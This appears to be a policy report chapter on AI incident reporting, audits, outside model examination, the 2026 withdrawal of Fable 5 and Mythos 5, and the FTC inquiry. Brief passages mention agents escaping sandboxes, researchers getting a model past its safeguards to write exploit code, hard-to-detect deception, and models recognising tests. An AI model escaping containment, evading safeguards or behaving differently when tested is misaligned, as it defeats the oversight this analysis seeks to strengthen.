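Mandatory reporting works best for events that are hard to hide, but reports of near misses depend on someone choosing to speak up. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, looked for lessons in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They found that reporting systems usually aim either to hold companies accountable for harm or to help an industry learn from its mistakes. A single system rarely does both well, because people who expect a fine will not volunteer information.

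Narrow escapes matter because they are so common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 percent of reported safety incidents caused no harm, and less than 1 percent caused major harm. A rule that applied only to major harm would have missed more than 99 percent of those incidents.

The best-known system for learning from incidents is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which began in 1975. If a pilot mishears an instruction and flies at the wrong altitude with no other aircraft nearby, probably nobody else will ever know unless the pilot reports it. The pilot can send a report to ASRS, whose staff remove the details that would identify the sender. With some exceptions, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates pilots and airlines, may not use the report to punish anyone. Reporting therefore carries little risk for the pilot and brings some protection.

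The FAA has NASA run the system. NASA has no power over airlines, so pilots do not have to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. Wei and Heim note that regulators sometimes avoid asking for reports because a large number might make the regulator look bad. Having NASA run the system also removes that temptation.

ASRS also regularly sends out information about hazards, some of which no other source had revealed, so people in aviation can see that somebody reads the reports. The FAA involved the industry in the design from the start, which helped to build trust.

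By 2023, ASRS had received more than 2 million reports, an average of over 40,000 a year. That is up from the 1.25 million cited in the older comparison with England's health service. People have evidently kept using the system for almost half a century, which is unusual for voluntary oversight. The totals do not show how many accidents it prevented, because there is no comparable aviation industry without it.

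The Federal Railroad Administration tried to copy ASRS with a confidential reporting system for railways, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railroad companies took part. Some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Protection and a separate receiver are therefore not enough if companies see no benefit.

Wei and Heim doubt that ASRS would transfer easily to AI. AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details, and their models can cause harm in almost any industry. Some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes also depend on labour unions, which are rare at AI companies.

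### What the AI laws borrow from aviation

California partly separates the agency that receives incident reports from the one that enforces the law. Companies report to the Office of Emergency Services, and only the attorney general can sue. But SB 53 does not stop the attorney general from using a report as evidence against the company that sent it. In Illinois, the attorney general receives every report directly. In New York, the office that receives reports must consider passing them on to the attorney general where appropriate.

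This is defensible for the severe incidents that these laws cover. A company that has caused a death should not escape a penalty by reporting it, and mandatory reporting can improve behaviour. Wei and Heim cite a study of state laws that required companies to report data breaches to the attorney general. Complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1 percent, possibly because the prospect of reporting made firms more careful. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report them even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent in states that closed this loophole. AI companies could exploit an unclear word such as "deceptive" in the same way.

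The AI laws offer much less for near misses than the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) does. Reports are confidential, but companies get no immunity, and the states have no duty to share lessons with other developers. Legislators get a yearly summary, which is a poor substitute for a prompt warning that engineers could act on.

Pilots also file their own reports, whereas the AI laws require the company to report. A separate part of SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports and tell the employee every month what the company is doing in response. These updates are the closest thing in the law to the feedback that pilots get.

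These protections cover only employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. "Illusion" is somewhat strong, because other employees keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law. But an engineer who finds a danger in someone else's project may not know which rules apply, and such doubt discourages reporting.

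### When more reports are good news

A rise in California's yearly total of reports may not mean that AI has become more dangerous, although newspapers will probably say it does. Suppose developers have 1,000 narrow escapes in one year and report 10 percent of them, or 100. The next year, better protection persuades staff to report 40 percent, while safer practices cut the number of narrow escapes to 800. The state then receives 320 reports, more than three times as many, even though the number of narrow escapes fell by a fifth.

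A fall in the number of incident reports can also be misleading, since staff may have given up on reporting. A regulator that promises to reduce the number of reports gives companies a reason not to report incidents.

To interpret a total number of reports, officials need to know what share of events people report. Wei and Heim cite research estimating that the FAA's systems capture 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most of the reports come from one central system, but at least ten other sources contribute, and overlapping reports help show what each source misses. When nearly all collisions are reported, a rise in reports most likely means more collisions.

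An AI regulator could make a similar check by searching a sample of a developer's monitoring records for incidents and counting how many the company had reported. It could also compare mild incidents with severe ones. If reports of near misses double while injuries stay level, the increase is probably due to better reporting. Both comparisons would have to account for the growing use of AI, since twice as many users could produce twice as many incidents even if the model is just as safe.

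### The developers' case for narrow reporting

AI companies have their own view of what they should have to report. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members (Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) are the kind of companies these laws regulate. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes the three activities in its title, which people often confuse.

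The Hugging Face case shows how information sharing, incident reporting and incident response differ. OpenAI would be sharing information if it told its rivals how the agents had escaped, so that they could check their own sandboxes. This kind of exchange is continuous and usually voluntary, and it goes in several directions. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after a particular event, usually because the law requires it. Incident response is the urgent work of stopping the agents, closing the holes they used and repairing the damage. The Forum points out that receiving a report does not give a state the ability to respond.

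The Forum wants governments to define reportable incidents narrowly and precisely, and to leave near misses to voluntary sharing. It argues that broad definitions would bury important reports under trivial ones, and that companies would share less with each other if doing so triggered a legal duty to report. It also warns that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if they require companies to explain an incident before they have found its cause.

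The Forum's members would benefit from narrow duties, so its arguments need checking against other evidence. Wei and Heim, who do not speak for the industry, agree that vague thresholds cause problems and that too many reports can overwhelm a system. They also favour a quick first notice with details to follow. The Forum's concern about deadlines is reasonable, but all three state laws largely meet it by letting a company amend its report later.

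The argument for leaving out near misses is weaker, because only a handful of companies would be reporting and a short notice takes little work. Arnold and Llerena suggest that states could require brief reports on a wide range of events and save the narrow definitions for more demanding disclosures. Companies could also combine less urgent events in a periodic report.

Voluntary sharing would also leave a gap in what governments know. The Forum's members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum says this has led to concrete safety improvements at member companies, though it gives no examples. So far the members have shared this information only among themselves, so six competitors could know about a near miss without any public official knowing. The Forum is still exploring how to share with governments.

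### Illinois's yearly audits

An auditor can look for what a company has failed to report. Illinois's law requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Morrison Foerster notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have no such requirement.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must have relevant experience and include people who understand the safety of frontier models. A developer that skips the audit faces the same fines as one that hides an incident.

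These rules would stop the crudest forms of bribery, but a developer could still hire someone more lenient the following year. That same pressure led auditors in Gujarat to invent readings when factories chose and paid them. The bill does not limit how many years an auditor may keep the same client, and nobody has to repeat a sample of the auditor's checks. It is also unclear whether a "financial interest" includes other paid work for the developer. If it does not, an audit firm could hope for a consulting contract worth far more than the audit.

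Illinois could fix much of this by assigning auditors itself and paying them from the fees it already collects from developers, without changing what auditors do. California is preparing to address part of the problem through two new laws. AB 1405 will set up a registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, and SB 813 creates a framework for organisations that verify the safety of AI systems. The proposals of November 2026 would make independent testing mandatory in California.

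The Illinois auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of documents that the developer has published with redactions. The developer can restrict how the auditor handles this material, including by limiting note-taking, forbidding copies and requiring that documents be read on its premises. Some restrictions are sensible because details of a model's weaknesses would help an attacker. But an auditor who cannot keep notes will struggle to defend a critical finding if the developer disputes it.

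The audit is also narrow in scope. The auditor checks whether the developer has published a safety framework, followed it and met the law's other transparency duties, and assesses the company's internal controls. The auditor does not have to judge whether the framework is adequate, so a developer could pass by following a weak one. The duty to report incidents is in a section of the bill that the audit does not cover. An auditor would examine it only indirectly, because the framework must explain how the developer identifies and responds to incidents.

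Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe the kind of material removed and why. The bill is less clear about what the state may see. One clause gives the emergency agency and the attorney general access to the report on request "with redactions", but another protects any unredacted copy they hold from public records requests. If the first clause prevails, the officials who enforce the law will have to rely on a version the developer has redacted.

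## Outside examination of AI models in use

Illinois's first yearly audits of AI developers are not due until 2028. For now, outsiders in the United States and Britain who want to examine a released model mostly need the company's consent or are limited to what any customer can see. Governments can also intervene when something alarms them, as the US government did twice in 2026.

### Who can look, and on whose terms

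| Examiner | Access | Legal basis | Who pays | When it looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Unreleased models and their safeguards, if the developer offers them | Voluntary agreement | UK government | Around a release, when invited |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | The same, plus some released models | Voluntary agreement | US government | Around a release, and occasionally later |
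| METR | Company reports, sometimes with private data, and models by arrangement | Agreement with the company | Donors | After both of Anthropic's Risk Reports, among other occasions |
| Independent researchers | The public product, or a model they can download | The same terms as other users | Employers, grants or bounties | Whenever they like |

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities and tries to get past their safeguards, but developers can refuse to let it test their models. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described reports that the institute would not get to test new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. Such refusals may be temporary, but an examiner that needs a developer's permission cannot require repeat tests.

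CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its access to American companies' unreleased models is also voluntary. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House completed a framework in August 2026 for testing how well models can hack. The framework was still unpublished in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), so outsiders could not tell whether it included any tests after release.

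CAISI doesn't need permission to test a model that anyone can download. In September 2025 it published tests of three models already in use, all from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Government testers may therefore find it easier to re-examine a foreign open-weight model than an American one that runs only on its developer's servers.

METR comes closest to a regular outside check on released models. In 2026 it published four reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports, counting its original and updated reviews of the February report separately. Those reports cover all the models Anthropic offers to the public, but METR mostly assessed Anthropic's arguments and evidence rather than testing each model again. Its reviews were also slow to appear, and by the time those of the August report came out, the report's description of the models was more than three months old. METR's access also depends largely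 on Anthropic's willingness to keep granting it.

Outsiders can also examine a company's own oversight. In 2026, an outside test of OpenAI's internal monitoring found gaps in its coverage, and the company extended that coverage.

Independent researchers can test a public chatbot whenever they choose, as reporters did when they compared Grok's answers under different prompts. But they usually cannot see other users' conversations, and may not know when the company has changed the model. In June 2026, Anthropic invited security researchers to report ways past the safeguards of its Fable 5 model through HackerOne, a service that handles such reports, but Anthropic decides what to do about the findings.

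Most of the planned outside examination of Fable 5 came before its launch. Anthropic said that the US government, the UK institute, several private organisations and its own staff had together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards. After the launch, researchers at Amazon reported a way past the safeguards, and CAISI tested them again. Neither examination followed a schedule, and CAISI's came only after the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw the model.

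### What practitioners told NIST

CAISI has also studied why monitoring after release is difficult. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025: one for federal staff, one for invited outside experts, and a larger meeting of a NIST consortium. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks and passages from the papers into six kinds of monitoring. The table gives one problem recorded for each kind.

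| Kind of monitoring | What it checks | One problem |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Correct answers to compare with its output are scarce |
| Operational | Whether the service runs steadily | Logs are scattered across many computers |
| Human factors | How people and the system affect each other, and whether its output is good | Researchers know little about how use changes people's behaviour |
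| Security | Whether the system is open to attack or misuse | Deceptive behaviour is hard to detect |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and standards | Many organisations do not track breaches of their terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people's wellbeing | Incident records can miss small harms to thousands of people |

These categories help show what a given test leaves out. A government test of a model's hacking skill belongs under security and would not have found the flattery in GPT-4o. Some workshop participants asked how to monitor sycophancy around the time OpenAI was withdrawing that update. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the papers, which focused more on security. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may be neglecting human factors, although the difference could also reflect who came to the workshops.

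Other problems affected every kind of monitoring. Participants said they lacked trusted standards, and it was often unclear what to measure or what to do about an anomaly. Companies that use a model cannot see inside it, while its developer may not know what they use it for. Monitoring costs money and needs experts who are hard to hire. Competition rewards speed, and companies have little incentive to report incidents or publish information that makes them look bad.

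Privacy is a harder problem because examiners learn most from real conversations, in which people tell chatbots about their health, work and families. Rao and colleagues point to tools that report only overall patterns of use, which protect users better. But an examiner who sees only totals may miss a rare and serious failure.

One participant remarked that third-party evaluations "are often one-off events", and another asked how to build something lasting. The study leaves basic questions open, including who should monitor a model, how often, what should trigger a new evaluation and when it is safe to stop. IRBs do have a default for how often to review riskier research, which is once a year.

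The study is good evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but it does not measure how much monitoring anyone does. The organisers chose whom to invite to two of the workshops, and a problem that many people mention is not necessarily the most serious one. The literature review includes papers only up to June 2025, so it misses more than a year of rapid change in AI.

Four of the study's eight authors had left NIST by the time it appeared. People change jobs for many reasons, but an agency that examines models needs staff who remember what they found last time. The FDA had the same problem with turnover among its drug reviewers in the 1990s.

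### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners who used it to defend computer systems.

Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including people in the United States and its own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it switched off both models for everyone. Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) describes automated work stopping halfway through and companies rushing to switch to rival models, some of them Chinese.

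In Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The government did not publish the order. The law firm Mayer Brown later set out its two legal grounds in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026):

- a 2018 law lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security;
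- an export rule lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

The department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had advised companies that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it had none. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The government could remove a released model within hours, but its legal authority to do so was less clear.

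The immediate cause was the report from Amazon's researchers. They had got Fable to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. It also said that perfect safeguards are probably impossible at present, so a general rule of recalling models over one narrow weakness would stop nearly all new releases.

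If Anthropic's tests were sound, its comparison with other models is a strong argument, because withdrawing Fable would have denied attackers very little. But the company was judging its own product, and the government published no evidence that would let outsiders check either side's claims. Officials may also have worried more about what else Fable's safeguards might miss than about this one weakness.

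### What changed before the models returned

The department relaxed the order on June 26, letting certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos again. In a letter that Fortune (2026) quoted, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that work with Anthropic on the risks had "yielded significant progress". The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned the next day.

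According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the main technical change was a new safety filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The filter also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The company also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, tell officials about serious weaknesses found later, and provide staff and computing power for joint research.

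Most of the promised testing would happen before release. For models already in use, the most useful commitment was to share new safeguards with the government so that it could test them independently. Anthropic and several partners also began drafting a common scale for how serious a weakness is. They proposed scoring each weakness by how much it adds to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is for others to find. The Amazon finding would presumably score low on the first measure, if Anthropic was right about the other models.

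CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own experts thought highly of the safeguards in place when the department acted, which weakens the case for the withdrawal. Strong safeguards can still have a dangerous gap, however.

The department never made clear which change had satisfied it, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted when the controls ended. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). Another developer could therefore learn little about which faults would make it lose a product or how to get the product back. The maker of Makena, by contrast, knew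 the grounds for withdrawal and got a hearing, though that procedure was far too slow.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the order's breadth unprecedented and argued that private, one-off orders leave the industry and the public uninformed. It also described speculation that the government was singling out Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic was not the only company under pressure, since the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, as DW reported. But without a published standard, outsiders could not tell whether the government had treated the two companies alike.

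Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The criticism of this order was reasonable, although companies often support such powers while preferring that they be used on others.

Export controls are also a poor fit for most faults in a released model. The order restricted only foreign nationals, and Americans lost access because Anthropic could not tell the two groups apart. A company that checked its users' passports could have kept selling the same model to Americans. The order was issued on grounds of foreign intelligence and national security, which would hardly cover a chatbot that encouraged delusions.

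### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can investigate companies that treat consumers unfairly or deceive them, confirmed on September 30, 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible safety risks. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reports that the companies and outside security researchers were then looking into tens of thousands of potential incidents. The day before the FTC's confirmation, leading AI companies had signed a pledge at the White House to police themselves, under rules similar to their existing practices.

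On October 14 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Each subpoena was more than 50 pages long, according to Curi (2026) in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. The agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on October 26, the day the company was pitching its shares to investors. People at other AI companies received similar demands, Curi (2026) also reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

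The FTC uses subpoenas to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit, so receiving one does not mean that the agency has found wrongdoing. A subpoena can still influence a company, and Anthropic warned investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models. The FTC can also demand internal documents that METR would see only if a company chose to share them.

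The FTC can probably act more easily against a company that breaks a safety promise than against one that never made any. If a company advertises that it tests every update for sycophancy, but its records show that it skipped several, the FTC could call the advertisement deceptive. If the company had promised nothing, the agency would have to show that the product was unfair to consumers. Companies therefore have a reason to keep their promises, but also to word them vaguely.

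The FTC has questioned OpenAI repeatedly, but on a different subject each time. In an earlier investigation, it asked for the company's advertisements, its statements about risks and its research into what customers understood, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz. In September 2025 it ordered seven chatbot makers, including OpenAI, to explain how they measured, tested and monitored their products' effects on children, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Meta, OpenAI Face FTC Inquiry on Chatbot Impact on Kids* (2025). If the agency sent the same questions about monitoring every year, it could see whether a company had cut its monitoring staff or stopped running a test.

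### One-off action and standing inspection

Both interventions gave the government leverage over products already on sale. They also targeted suspected problems, which can be more efficient than random checks, as the Gujarat inspections suggested. A regulator that learns of a dangerous weakness should be able to act before the next annual visit.

But someone has to report a problem first. The government learned of Fable's weakness because Amazon's researchers looked for one and an American company passed on the concern. Officials might never hear of a fault that customers don't notice, or that they enjoy. Routine visits to AI developers might catch such faults. In California, random inspections made workplaces safer.

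The EU comes closer to a right of inspection. Its AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate a serious risk, or when a company's documents are not enough to show whether it has followed the law. The office does not have to wait for an invitation, but the act sets no timetable for these evaluations.

Frontier developers are few enough that one agency could visit all of them every year. The agency would need enough money to keep skilled staff, and a legal right to see the system that customers use, including its current prompt, tools and filters.

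Testing the model again would not be enough. On a service that answers a billion queries a day, a failure that occurs once in a million queries happens about 1,000 times a day. If the failure starts at a random time and an inspector comes every six months, it will continue for three months on average before the next visit and occur about 90,000 times. The inspector would then need to run about three million queries to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it once. Models also often identify a query as a possible test, which weakens periodic tests as evidence of how they behave in use.

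Searching real conversations would work better, because they would already contain the failures. To protect users' privacy, the company could run the inspector's search on its own computers and hand over only counts and a few anonymised examples, much as hospitals do in the FDA's surveillance network for devices. The inspector would need to confirm that the company had run the search honestly, perhaps by watching it run on a randomly chosen day's records.

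The conversations must still exist when the inspector arrives. Anthropic began requiring 30 days' retention of customer data with Fable so that it could investigate attempts to defeat the safeguards, and said this had a real downside with customers. If it deleted everything after 30 days, an inspector who came twice a year would find about a sixth of the conversations since the last visit. Keeping them all for six months would solve that problem but leave far more private material for a thief to steal. Monthly searches would avoid both problems if the agency had enough staff to read the results.
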